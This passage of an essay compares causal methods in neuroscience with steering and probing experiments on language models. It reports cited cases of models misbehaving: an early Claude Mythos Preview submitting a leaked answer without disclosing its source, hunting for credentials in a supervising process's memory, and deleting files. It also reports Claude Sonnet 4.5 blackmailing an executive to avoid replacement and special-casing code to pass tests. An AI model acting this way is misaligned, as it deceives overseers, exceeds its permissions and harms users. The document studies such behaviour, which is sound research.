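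In recordings from mice, Wang and colleagues first predicted neural activity from the tracked positions of the nose, tongue and jaw. A neural network that used the whole video explained on average 330 per cent more variance. Adjusting for only the three tracked points would therefore have left most of the predictable movement-related activity in the data. Even the full video did not show the hind legs or much of the animal's posture.

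Adjusting for more variables is not always safer. If a neuron affects the choice through a movement, holding the movement constant hides a real effect. If a variable results from both the activity and the behaviour, holding it constant can create a correlation where there was none, for the same reason that selecting transcripts can. To choose what to adjust for, a researcher must already know much of the causal graph. Macke and Nienborg add that when unmeasured factors dominate, as they think is likely in some neuroscience experiments, it can be impossible to draw any causal conclusion from correlations.

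## Activity that follows or monitors the behaviour

Reverse causation and monitoring can take several forms, which differ in what would follow if someone changed the response:

- A decision that is still forming sends signals back to the cells that supply its evidence. Those cells may still influence the outcome.
- An act or a piece of text produces the response once it exists. The response comes too late to affect that act, but it may affect the next one.
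- The response registers what the system is doing and has no influence on it. This is a pure *monitoring signal*.
- The response registers what the system is doing and also restrains it, like a brake.

A brake is the easiest of these to misread, because it is most active when the conduct it restrains is most likely.

### Feedback from a decision still forming

In the 2000s, the prevailing theory of choice probability was that chance variation in the firing of sensory cells influences decisions. Nienborg and Cumming (2009) derived a prediction from this theory in *Decision-related activity in sensory neurons reflects more than a neuron's causal effect*. If a cell's noise affects the choice because the brain treats the cell's firing as evidence, the noise should have the most effect when the brain gives that evidence the most weight. Choice probability should therefore fall during a trial if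 the brain gives later evidence less weight.

Two macaques looked at a patch of dots that differed slightly between the left and right eyes. This difference, called binocular disparity, makes a patch look nearer or farther than its surroundings. The disparity changed at random 96 times a second for two seconds, and the monkey then reported "near" or "far" with an eye movement. During the task, the researchers recorded from 76 disparity-sensitive cells in V2, an early visual area. They analysed only trials without an added near or far signal, so the choices depended on random fluctuations in the disparity and on whatever else varied in the monkey's brain.

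To find out when the evidence affected the choice, they subtracted the average stimulus before "far" choices from the average stimulus before "near" choices. A large difference at some moment means that the disparity at that moment influenced the choice. This difference, known as the *psychophysical kernel*, shrank substantially over the two seconds, so the monkeys relied mainly on what they saw early. But in the 57 cells with a choice probability above 0.5, the average choice probability levelled off after about half a second and did not shrink. This mismatch tended to be greater in the cells that predicted choices best.

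The experiment also varied the reward, which roughly tripled after three correct answers in a row and stayed large until the monkey's next mistake. The monkeys performed better when the large reward was available, and the kernel for the first second was larger, which means they relied more on the stimulus. Choice probability fell, although it should have risen if it came only from sensory noise. Nienborg and Cumming suggest that a monkey often starts a trial with a bias towards one answer, and that this bias also alters the firing of V2 cells. When the monkey relies more on the stimulus, the bias has less effect on the choice, so the firing it alters predicts the choice less well.

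Nienborg and Cumming also examined how firing differed between choices. For each cell, they estimated how many spikes a frame of each disparity produced, separately for trials that ended in the cell's preferred choice and trials that ended in the other. Before preferred choices, responses at all disparities were multiplied by a common factor (a change in *gain*), which averaged 1.16. Cells with larger gain changes had higher choice probabilities (a correlation of 0.44). The number of extra spikes added equally at every disparity was close to zero and had no systematic relation to choice probability. Random spiking can produce a small apparent gain change even if influence runs only from cell to choice, but a shuffling analysis showed that this effect was too small to explain the result. Attention to a visual feature is known to change gain in this way, so Nienborg and Cumming concluded that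 a signal resembling attention reaches V2 from elsewhere in the brain.

V2 may influence the decision, but the results show that this influence cannot be the whole explanation. The extra signal could come from the decision itself, or from a bias that exists before the trial and is a common cause of the firing and the choice. The reward result fits a bias particularly well. Nienborg and Cumming also concede that cells with no influence of their own might produce the same data if they were correlated, in a sufficiently complicated way, with cells that do have influence.

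In a follow-up, *Predicting perceptual decisions from the activity of individual sensory neurons*, Nienborg (2011) proposed and tested the idea that top-down feedback can reach the right cells only where the brain arranges them in a map, with similar preferences close together. The primary visual cortex (V1) has no such map for disparity, and studies of disparity tasks had found no choice-related activity there. V1 does have a map for the orientation of lines, and in an orientation task its mean choice probability was 0.55, as expected. However, neighbouring cells in a map also share inputs, so correlated noise could explain this result too.

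### The limits of timing

Nienborg and Cumming compared the choice signal with a weighting that the monkeys had adopted by themselves. Levi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding*, changed the weighting deliberately. Two monkeys watched seven 150-millisecond pulses of motion and judged the overall direction. Depending on the session, the motion was on average equally strong in all the pulses, stronger in the later ones, or stronger in the earlier ones. The monkeys adjusted by giving more weight to the pulses that were usually strong.

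The researchers recorded groups of MT cells and looked for the weighted combination of their firing that best predicted the choice. In every condition, this signal was strongest after the pulses that the monkeys relied on most. It also continued after the motion stopped, and its choice probability exceeded 0.7 during the wait of at least half a second before the eye movement. Noise in the cells' response to motion cannot account for this.

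Simple feedback does not fit the data well either. If an "up" decision boosted the cells that prefer upward motion, the cells most sensitive to motion direction should also carry most of the choice signal. But a cell's sensitivity correlated at only 0.04 with its weight in predicting the choice, compared with 0.65 for its weight in predicting the stimulus. Levi and colleagues therefore regard the choice signal as a separate cognitive signal that happens to be present in MT. One weakness is that the three conditions always came in the same order, with different cells in each. However, the changes did not follow the steady trend that general learning would produce.

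A late choice signal supports feedback more strongly than an early one supports an influence of the neurons on the decision. The early difference that Britten and colleagues found could reflect an expectation formed before the stimulus appeared. Feedback from a decision can also arrive early if the animal decides quickly. *Rapid shape detection signals in area V4* describes cells whose timing was consistent with both a contribution to the decision and feedback from the coming eye movement.

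A choice signal with a simple time course can have two sources. Wimmer, Compte and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory integration dynamics in a hierarchical network explains choice probabilities*, simulated a sensory circuit connected in both directions to a decision circuit. When they removed the feedback connections, choice probability rose quickly and then faded, because the decision circuit settled into a state that later evidence no longer changed. With feedback as the only source, choice probability climbed slowly to a plateau. With both sources, the fading and growing parts added up to a roughly constant level. A flat curve like the one in V2 is therefore compatible with a causal contribution early in the trial.

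Wimmer and colleagues reanalysed MT recordings from classic dot-motion experiments. Some trials repeated the same random dot pattern, and others each used a new one. In the first second, mean choice probability was 0.532 with new patterns and 0.512 with repeated ones. In the next second, the figures were 0.529 and 0.533, so the pattern no longer made a detectable difference. The early gap is small, but the results suggest that the monkeys used the evidence mainly in the first second and that something other than the dots maintained the choice signal afterwards. They do not show that any given cell influenced the choice, because the random dots are a common cause that affects many cells at once.

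In a circuit with feedback loops, a spike can be both a consequence of the emerging decision and a cause of the final one. Macke and Nienborg point out that in models of this kind, sensory cells still influence the decision despite the feedback, unless the animal commits to a choice before the trial ends.

Finding which cells have the highest choice probabilities does not necessarily reveal the direction of causation either. If the brain combines the cells' responses in the best linear way, a cell's choice probability should grow with its sensitivity to the stimulus. According to *Task-induced neural covariability as a signature of approximate Bayesian learning and inference*, feedback of the animal's changing beliefs should also produce this relationship.

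### Separating the stimulus from the choice

If the brain treats a cell's spikes as evidence for the cell's preferred stimulus, the animal should choose that stimulus more often when the cell fires more. Feedback from the decision, however, can change the cell's firing in a way unrelated to its preference. Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017), in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons*, used this difference to compare two areas that respond to self-motion, the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd) and the ventral intraparietal area (VIP). They moved monkeys forwards, or showed them a pattern that simulated the movement, and the monkeys reported whether they were heading to the left or right of straight ahead.

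When the heading is close to straight ahead, a monkey will choose left on some trials and right on others, which makes it possible to separate heading from choice. The researchers fitted an equation to each cell:

firing rate = β₁ × heading + β₂ × choice + constant

where choice is +1 for right and −1 for left. They also calculated two partial correlations, one between firing and heading with the choice held constant, and one between firing and choice with the heading held constant.

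Activity depended mainly on heading in MSTd and mainly on choice in VIP. In VIP, a cell's preferred heading generally did not predict which choice went with more firing. Some cells fired more for leftward headings but also fired more before rightward choices. In MSTd, by contrast, many cells respond both to visual motion and to signals from the balance organs, and those that preferred the same heading for both usually also fired more before choices in that direction. The choice signal in MSTd is therefore easier to reconcile with activity influencing the choice than the one in VIP. Inactivation experiments support this interpretation, because inactivating MSTd impairs heading judgements and inactivating VIP does not.

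Ordinary choice probability can hide this difference. Suppose that a cell receives only a signal about the choice and fires an average of 14 spikes before "right" and 10 before "left", whatever the heading. If the monkey is correct on 90 per cent of trials, the cell averages 13.6 spikes for rightward headings and 10.4 for leftward ones. A researcher would conclude that the cell prefers rightward motion and then find that it also fires more before rightward choices. The two findings must agree, because the choice signal created the apparent preference. When Zaidel and colleagues simulated cells with unrelated heading and choice signals, the mean choice probability was 0.63.

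The separation could be checked in cells that earlier experiments had also tested while the monkeys kept their eyes still and made no choice. The heading preferences measured in those experiments matched the heading part of the cells' responses. They did not match the choice part, except in MSTd when the monkeys were physically moved. The method therefore appears to separate the two signals correctly. It does not identify the source of the choice signal, because an unmeasured input to both the cell and the decision could also be unrelated to the cell's preferred heading.

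### Responses to something already done

The error-related negativity is a classic example of a brain response to an act. When people press the wrong button in a fast task, scalp electrodes record a brief negative voltage over the front and middle of the head, which peaks within about a tenth of a second after the press. This signal distinguishes mistakes from correct responses, but its peak cannot have caused the press because it comes afterwards. The signal could still contribute to later behaviour, such as slowing down on the next trial.

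Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a similar order of events in a language model. An early version of the model had instructions not to read the database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it wrote a search query that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No concerning features were active while it wrote the query, which suggested to Anthropic that the access was accidental. After the answer appeared, features for cheating and for possessing privileged information became strongly active. These features did not produce the query, but they may have influenced the next step, in which the model submitted the leaked figure without disclosing its source.

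Because a language model reads its own output as input, its response to one token can always affect the next. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied this through *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p log p, summing over all possible tokens

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is near zero when one token has nearly all the probability. In one experiment, five models trained as assistants each processed answers to the same 20 prompts, including their own answers and those of the other models. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's.

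One internal pattern tracks surprise, meaning how unlikely the latest token was according to the model's previous prediction. Changing this pattern changed the entropy of the output, so it responds to existing text and also affects later text. Another pattern tracked the entropy itself and was easy to read out, but steering the model along it hardly changed the entropy. This second pattern therefore seems mostly to register the model's uncertainty rather than affect it.

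### Signals that only register

Activity that only monitors behaviour can predict it very well. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe on activations at the end of a model's written reasoning about mathematics problems. In the three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the probe separated wrong solutions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.95 on new problems. The model's stated confidence was much less useful, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

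Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to correct the reasoning. When they subtracted the probe's direction during generation, accuracy rose from 53 per cent to at most 56 per cent in this model, and from 60 to at most 64 per cent in one with seven billion parameters. They also blended in activations from a correct solution, and an equal blend reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 65 per cent to zero. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic, not causal.

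This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Blending activations made the model's output incoherent, so the test is little evidence of what the error signal normally does. In another test, on problems that the larger model solved only some of the time, subtracting the direction raised accuracy from 33 to 47 per cent. That gain may mean little. Every accuracy reported for this model in the test is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests that it solved only two more problems out of 15.

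If the signal is an alarm, removing it would not be expected to repair the faulty reasoning that set it off. Researchers could test for an alarm by strengthening the signal instead and recording whether the model stops, expresses doubt or checks its work.

It is also unclear whether the signal reflects mistakes. A probe on the first step of the reasoning predicted the final outcome with an AUROC of 0.79, before an error had appeared in the text. The probe might have been detecting that the problem was hard for the model, which would make difficulty a common cause of the signal and the later mistake. To test this, Yuan and colleagues compared several attempts at the same problem. On the 18 problems that the smaller model solved in some attempts but not others, the average probe score was 0.48 for wrong attempts and 0.28 for right ones, so difficulty is not the whole explanation.

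Other researchers have found a similar gap between detection and control for false statements. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), steering based on a probe did not correct them in any of the seven models tested.

### A signal that registers and restrains

Anthropic found features in Claude Mythos Preview that were active during misconduct but could also suppress it. In one episode, a user asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it lacked the credentials, and the user replied that the model had done this before. The model searched the file system for credentials, then tried to extract them from the memory of its supervising process. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active at intervals throughout the episode and peaked when the model proposed tools for reading that memory.

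The researchers tested whether the feature encouraged the search by rerunning the episode many times while steering the model with the feature. When they amplified it strongly, the model searched for credentials much less. Often it stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. These effects appeared at strengths well below those that make the output incoherent.

Steering in the opposite direction also reduced the search, but in a different way. The model carried on with the task by ordinary means instead of refusing, and never considered looking in the process's memory.

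In some other settings, the effect changed direction with the strength of the steering. A moderate increase in a feature of this kind made the misconduct more frequent, and a larger one made it less frequent because the model refused more often. Anthropic interprets these results as a "dual role", in which the feature both represents the risky action and carries a negative connotation. A small increase would make the idea more prominent and the model more likely to act on it, while a larger one would set off a process of guilt or refusal. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature all represent negative, agitated emotions, which supports this interpretation, but the similarity was weak. The top three had a cosine similarity of 0.13 with the feature, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

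Steering the feature changed the model's behaviour, so the feature does more than monitor it, at least at the strengths tested. Nor does the feature simply inhibit the search, because reducing it should then have made the search more frequent. One possible reason it did not is that the steering applied to every token, including those at which the model was working out what to do. Reducing the feature may have removed the idea of the search along with the warning signal.

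To test whether the feature restrains the model or only registers the risk, researchers could let the model form its plan and reduce the feature only from that point on. If the feature normally restrains the model, the model should then carry out the plan in more runs. If it only registers the risk, the proportion should stay the same. The changes would also need to stay within the feature's normal range without steering, because a refusal at an artificially high level shows that the feature can stop the model, but not that its ordinary activity does so.

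### Why a brake can look like a cause

A small model shows how a restraining signal can rise and fall with the very conduct it reduces. Let T be the temptation to do something, with variance 1. Let A be an alarm that tracks the temptation imperfectly, and let B be how far the behaviour goes:

A = T + e, where e is independent noise with variance 0.25

B = 2T − A

Temptation drives the behaviour and the alarm holds it back. Substituting the first equation into the second gives B = T − e. The variances of A and B are then both 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and their covariance is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so

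corr(A, B) = 0.75 / 1.25 = +0.6

An observer will see more of the behaviour (B) when the alarm (A) is high. But if an experimenter raises A by one unit without changing the temptation (T), B falls by one unit, according to the equation for B. The correlation is positive because A is high mainly when T is high, and T affects B more than A does.

The same correlation could come from an alarm that encourages the behaviour or one that has no effect on it. In each row of this table, A = T + e as before, and the extra noise in B has the variance needed to make the variance of B 1.25:

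| Role of A | Equation for B | corr(A, B) | Effect on B of raising A by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages the behaviour | 0.6A + noise | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Only registers the temptation | 0.75T + noise | +0.6 | 0 |
| Restrains the behaviour | 2T − A | +0.6 | −1 |

If all the variables follow bell curves, no number of observations of A and B can distinguish the rows. A good measure of temptation (T) would help, because in the last row B falls as A rises among cases with equal temptation. In the credential episode, features for persisting after failure and for trying a fallback method were active alongside the one for risky code, and Anthropic speculates that the drive to finish the task outweighed the model's assessment of the risk. The persistence and fallback features might serve as a rough measure of T.

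An alarm that suppresses the behaviour more strongly can still be uncorrelated with it. If B = 2T − bA, where A is the alarm and B is the behaviour, the covariance of A and B is 2 − 1.25b. At b = 1.6 the correlation is zero, although raising the alarm by one unit lowers the behaviour by 1.6. A researcher who looked only for features that correlate with misconduct would miss this one.

A correlation can also match the causal effect. In the same model, positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions, and steering with them made those actions more frequent.

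### Forcing the behaviour

The direct test for reverse causation, as in the earlier coin-toss example, is to set the behaviour and see whether the internal response follows.

In animal experiments, the experimenter can instruct the response. On some trials, a cue shows the monkey which light to look at, regardless of how the dots move. If a visual cell fires differently before instructed left and right eye movements when the dots are the same, then the movement, its preparation or the cue must be affecting the cell. This result needs a control for the cue itself, which may change where the monkey directs its attention. If the cell fires the same way before both movements, feedback from a perceptual decision could still affect it when the monkey judges the dots, which it did not have to do to follow the cue.

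A researcher can write the start of a language model's reply and let the model continue from there, a technique called *prefilling*. Suppose that the model's activity projects strongly onto a refusal direction twenty tokens into a refusal. To test whether the refusing words produced this projection, the researcher keeps the prompt the same, starts some replies with an apology and others with a helpful sentence, and compares the projections afterwards. Because the prompt is the same, any difference must come from the prefilled text.

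If the projection follows the written words, those words account for at least part of it. The test doesn't rule out that the projection also affects the words that come next.

Prefilling an answer with unlikely text can give misleading results, because the model also responds to how unexpected the text is. G. and Lindsey found that models trained as assistants largely settle on the topic of their answer to an open-ended prompt before writing the first token. When a prefill introduced a different topic, the entropy of the output rose. A researcher who prefills the answer to a harmless question with an apology might therefore mistake the model's response to unexpected text for a response to refusing. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing a prompt that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, and using openings that the model itself produced on different runs.

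A researcher can force a model to output particular words without making it decide to say them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted an out-of-place word into a Claude model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually replied that the word was an accident. But if the researchers had also added a representation of the word to the model's activations before the word appeared, the model was more likely to accept it as intended. Its answer must therefore depend partly on those earlier activations, and not only on the text. Internal activity that reflects what the model had planned to say could thus stay the same when a researcher forces different words, even though that activity is a consequence of the model's decision.

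## Setting the activity: stimulation and steering

Forcing a behaviour can show that internal activity follows from it. To test whether the activity also influences the behaviour, researchers set the activity themselves and observe what the subject or model does. Neuroscientists usually do this by passing a weak electric current into the brain, while interpretability researchers use steering.

### Why setting a response reveals its effects

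Let S stand for the experimenter's setting, with S = 1 when the experimenter raises the internal response R and S = 0 otherwise. A difference in the behaviour B between the two settings shows that R affects B if three premises hold:

- S changes R.
- S is independent of everything else that affects B.
- S can affect B only through R.

Because S is independent of the other influences on B, such as an animal's motivation or the wording of a prompt, those influences are the same on average at both settings, so the difference in B must come from S. And because S can affect B only through R, R must affect B. If only a common cause linked R and B, or if the decision merely produced R, changing S would not change B.

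Fixing R at a chosen value removes all the arrows into it. Stimulation and steering usually add to R instead, so its ordinary causes keep acting. The argument still works, because those causes act equally, on average, at both settings. In the earlier example from Weichwald and Peters, R and B have a common cause, and each unit of R also raises B by one. If an experimenter adds one unit to R on a random half of trials, B is on average one unit higher on those trials, which is the true effect of R.

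Experimenters can easily make the intervention independent of other causes of the behaviour. In an animal, they stimulate on randomly chosen trials. In a language model, they run the same prompts with and without steering, so the two sets of runs don't differ before steering is applied. If a developer instead steered a model towards calm only when a conversation looked dangerous, the steered conversations would contain more misconduct than the others, even if steering had no effect.

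The premise that S acts only through R is much more fragile. A current excites whatever lies near the electrode, and adding a direction to a model's activations changes the projection onto every other direction that is not perpendicular to it. Suppose that in the example S also raises B by two units through another route. B then rises by three units instead of one, and the researcher overestimates the effect of R threefold. If R had no effect, B would still rise by two units. Running more trials would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error, so researchers need controls that rule out particular alternative routes.

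### Stimulating area MT

Cells in MT that prefer the same direction of motion lie together in columns, so a current at one point can excite many similar cells at once. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes an experiment that used this layout to bias monkeys' judgements in the moving-dots task. The researchers looked for places where the preferred direction stayed the same over at least 150 micrometres of electrode travel. They showed the dots in the cells' receptive field, the part of the visual scene the cells respond to, and moved them in the preferred or the opposite direction. On a random half of the trials, they passed 10-microampere pulses through the electrode 200 times a second while the dots were on. An earlier study suggested that such a current directly excites cells within about 85 micrometres of the electrode tip.

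If the monkey's brain uses activity in these cells as evidence of motion in their preferred direction, the current should make the monkey report that direction more often. The researchers measured the effect as the extra percentage of dots that would have had to move in the preferred direction to change the choices by the same amount. This was 7.7 per cent at one site and 20.1 per cent at another. By comparison, in one recording session without stimulation, a monkey judged the direction correctly on 82 per cent of trials when only 6.1 per cent of the dots moved together.

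The researchers stimulated 62 sites in three monkeys and found a significant effect at 30, compared with about three expected by chance. At 29 of the 30, the monkeys' choices shifted towards the cells' preferred direction. If shifts in either direction were equally likely, 29 or more would go this way in about one in 35 million experiments.

Several observations make a side route unlikely:

- The current might have pushed the eyes towards one of the lights directly. But the position of the light that stood for the preferred direction varied widely between sites and had no systematic link to the direction of motion.
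- The current might have spread across MT. But in one case, the researchers biased the choices in opposite directions at two sites only 250 micrometres apart, where the cells had opposite preferences.
- The monkey might have noticed the current, or the current might have disturbed its vision generally. But the effect was much weaker or absent when the dots lay outside the receptive field of the stimulated cells.

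In a later version of the experiment, the monkey could answer as soon as it was ready. Stimulation sped up choices of the preferred direction and slowed choices of the opposite direction, as expected if the added activity counted as evidence.

Choice probability is calculated from the spike count of one cell, whereas the current excites a cluster of cells and perhaps others connected to them. Newsome and colleagues say they did not know exactly which cells were affected. The experiment is strong evidence that groups of MT cells with a shared preference can influence a monkey's choice, but it does not show what any one cell contributes.

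### When the same stimulation has no effect

The 32 sites without a significant effect also need an explanation. Most MT cells respond to binocular disparity, the cue to depth, as well as to direction of motion, but some patches of MT are strongly selective for disparity and others only weakly. DeAngelis and Newsome (2004), in *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, found that much of the variation in the effect of stimulation depended on this selectivity, even though disparity was irrelevant to the task. They stimulated 102 sites in three monkeys that were judging only the direction of motion. All the sites were strongly selective for direction, and the dots always had a disparity to which the cells responded well.

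In two of the monkeys, the more selective a site was for disparity, the less effect the current had on direction judgements (correlations of −0.69 and −0.52). At one weakly selective site, the current had the same effect as making an extra 38.7 per cent of the dots move together. At a strongly selective site in the same monkey, it had no detectable effect. Poorer information about direction at the more disparity-selective sites is unlikely to explain the weaker effect, because in a separate set of 571 recordings, selectivity for disparity was almost unrelated to selectivity for direction.

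The third monkey showed no such pattern (a correlation of −0.025), and stimulation often worked at strongly disparity-selective sites. This monkey could also perform well with weaker motion, with an average threshold of 16.1 per cent of the dots, compared with 21.5 and 22.8 per cent for the others. DeAngelis and Newsome suggest that the animals used different strategies, and that the third monkey drew on a larger pool of cells.

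One of the first two monkeys later learned to judge depth instead. In that task the pattern reversed, and stimulation had more effect at sites that were more selective for disparity (a correlation of 0.45). Whether a response affects behaviour can therefore depend on the task and on what the individual animal has learned. A stimulation experiment tests the arrow from R to B only under its own conditions, so a null result at one site is weak evidence about what the same cells do in another task.

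The dependence on disparity is further evidence against side routes. If the current had worked by spreading out of MT to the cells that control the eyes, the disparity preferences of the stimulated cells probably would not have mattered so much.

### Emotion vectors and preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues' study of emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one of the most detailed comparisons of correlation and intervention in a language model. The model tended to prefer activities that gave a high projection onto the "blissful" vector and a low one onto the "hostile" vector, but the activity descriptions could have produced both the projections and the preferences.

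To test this, the researchers steered with a vector while the model read an option, and recorded how its choices changed. They expressed preferences as Elo scores, a rating system from chess. On the standard scale, a lead of d points gives a probability of winning of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Steering with "blissful" raised the scores by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. If the model had chosen an activity in half of its comparisons, it would choose it in about 77 per cent with the "blissful" vector and about 15 per cent with the "hostile" one. The wording of the description stayed the same, so it can't explain the change.

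The researchers steered with 35 vectors. The more positively a vector correlated with preference, the more steering with it raised preference (r = 0.85). If the original correlations had come only from the descriptions, steering should have had no effect.

This is less evidence than 35 separate successes would be. The emotion vectors differ mainly in *valence*, how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is. If only one general direction for pleasantness affected the model's preferences, every vector that overlaps with it would correlate with preference, and steering with each vector would shift preference in proportion to its overlap. The agreement could then be just as close, even though nothing specific to bliss or hostility had any effect.

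### Emotion vectors and misconduct

Sofroniew and colleagues also studied blackmail in a fictional scenario. The model acts as an email assistant at a company and learns from its inbox that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the released version too often recognises the scenario as a test.

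The researchers first looked for a correlation by running six versions of the prompt 50 times each. The "desperate" vector was more active on the versions that led to more blackmail, and the "calm" vector was less active. But six prompts provide only six independent comparisons, and other differences between the prompts could have affected both the vectors' activity and the rate of blackmail.

Steering kept the prompt the same. The researchers expressed its strength as a fraction of the usual length of the model's activation vector, so 0.05 means adding a vector one twentieth as long. In one scenario, the model blackmailed the executive in these shares of its runs:

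| Vector | Subtracted (−0.05) | No steering | Added (+0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |

Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, so neither pleasant nor unpleasant emotion in general was responsible. Subtracting the "nervous" vector increased blackmail, and the model then expressed few moral reservations.

With "angry", the blackmail rate peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and then fell. At a strength of 0.1, the model told the whole company about the affair, which was no longer blackmail because the model had given up its leverage. Behaviour can get worse while the rate on one measure falls, so researchers also need to read what the steered model writes.

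The results for cheating on programming tasks were similar. The model had to write code that passed a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all. Across seven such tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 per cent with "desperate" at −0.1 to about 70 per cent at +0.1. With "calm", it fell from about 65 per cent to about 10 per cent over the same range.

In one task, the model had to add up a list of numbers faster than an ordinary sum can run. The numbers in the test lists happened to be evenly spaced, so a formula that relied on the spacing would pass the tests but give wrong answers for many other lists. The unsteered model used the formula in 30 per cent of runs. Steering with "desperate" at +0.05 raised this to 100 per cent, and steering at −0.05 lowered it to zero.

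The text that the model wrote while cheating helps to show how the steering worked. When the researchers subtracted the "calm" vector, the text included agitated capitals and a question about whether the model was supposed to cheat. Those frantic words might have encouraged the cheating. But when the researchers added the "desperate" vector, the model sometimes cheated in composed, methodical prose. In those runs, the vector cannot have caused the cheating through visibly emotional language.

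Adding "calm" improved the model's conduct in some respects, but it also made the model more *sycophantic*, meaning more inclined to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Adding "happy" or "loving" also increased sycophancy.

### Emotion vectors and destructive actions

In Claude Mythos Preview, calm-like emotions had a harmful effect. Anthropic studied destructive actions during programming, such as deleting files without being asked, or changing a live database when the user had only asked for a diagnosis. The researchers took transcripts of real internal coding sessions, cut them off just before a destructive action, and had an earlier version of the model continue them many times.

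Adding vectors for positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less before acting and take more destructive actions. Vectors for negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia, and for careful personalities, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious", had the opposite effects. The researchers had found the personality vectors by contrasting the activations of models told to behave in different ways.

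The contrast with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a reason to avoid general rules such as "calm makes a model safer". Both the models and the kinds of misconduct were different. The results may have differed because one model reached blackmail through a long chain of reasoning that justified it, whereas the other was more likely to take destructive actions when it did not reason first.

Anthropic also measured the activity of the same vectors without steering. In the steps before a destructive action, the positive emotion vectors were on average more active than in similar transcripts where the model paused to think, and the negative emotion and careful-personality vectors were less active. Each difference had the sign expected from the steering results, which rules out the brake pattern described earlier.

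Two features of the design limit the conclusion. Anthropic tried a large panel of vectors and reported the groups with reliable effects, so the reported effects are probably larger than those of a typical vector. The unsteered comparison compared destructive actions with pauses for thought rather than with harmless actions, so the positive vectors may precede action of any kind.

### Controls for steering

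Almost any large enough change to a model's activations will alter its output. To show that the content of a direction matters, researchers compare it with other directions, strengths and signs:

| Control | Explanation that it excludes | Explanation that it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Any push of this size changes the behaviour | The real direction disrupts the model more than a random one |
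| Direction from shuffled labels | Something common to all the example texts, such as their topic, is responsible | Another property always accompanies the concept in the examples |
| Random direction with equal disruption of unrelated output | General disruption is responsible | The real direction has a specific side effect |
| Several strengths | The model breaks down abruptly above some level | A side effect grows steadily with strength |
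| Both signs | The change is damage that looks the same either way | A side effect reverses with the sign |

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) applied all of these to four models with seven or eight billion parameters and to seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and resistance to being shut down. For each behaviour, Raj took pairs of answers to the same question, one that showed the behaviour and one that did not, and averaged the differences between their activations. Raj then measured the probability that the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour, out of the two answers. Raj chose the layer and strength of steering on one set of questions and measured the effect on another, so the effect could not come from settings that happened to suit the second set.

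Raj tested 109 distinct combinations of model, behaviour, layer and strength, each against 20 directions of each control type. On average, steering moved the probability by 12.4 percentage points in the intended direction.

To make the shuffled-label directions, Raj swapped the two answers in each pair at random before averaging. For the directions with equal disruption, Raj measured disruption by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for the next token without steering (p) and with it (q):

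D = Σ p log(p/q), summing over all possible tokens

Raj then adjusted the strength of each random direction until its average D on 48 prompts about the other behaviours was within 10 per cent of the real direction's.

The average effect of every type of control was close to zero. That alone is weak evidence, because a random direction is as likely to reduce a behaviour as to increase it, so large effects could cancel out. Stronger evidence is that the real direction usually beat nearly all of its controls. It exceeded their 97.5th percentile in 105 of the 109 combinations for random directions of equal length, in 92 for those with equal disruption, and in 79 for shuffled labels. The percentile is rough because there were only 20 controls of each type, but the results show that general disruption can't explain most of the effects. They also show that the example texts alone can sometimes yield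 a direction that works nearly as well as the real one.

Shuffling the labels does not rule out the most important confounds. Suppose the refusals in the example pairs are always more formal than the helpful answers. Shuffling removes the difference in formality along with the difference in refusal, so the shuffled direction has no effect. The real direction contains both differences and passes the test, even if its effect comes entirely from formality. A better control for this confound would be a direction built from formal and informal texts that do not differ in refusal.

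Raj's tests on longer answers show why it is useful to steer both ways. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 4 for how far they showed the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Steered against | No steering | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination (making things up) | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended. Refusal fell when Raj steered against it but did not rise when Raj steered towards it. Hallucination rose slightly in both cases, which looks more like mild damage to the model than control of a concept. Testing only steering towards hallucination would have made this look like a small success. Even when a direction reliably changes which of two given answers a model selects, it may not control the same behaviour in free text.

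### From "can influence" to "does influence"

A well-controlled steering experiment shows that R *can* influence B, but not that ordinary variation in R *does*, because the experimenter may have pushed R to values it never reaches on its own.

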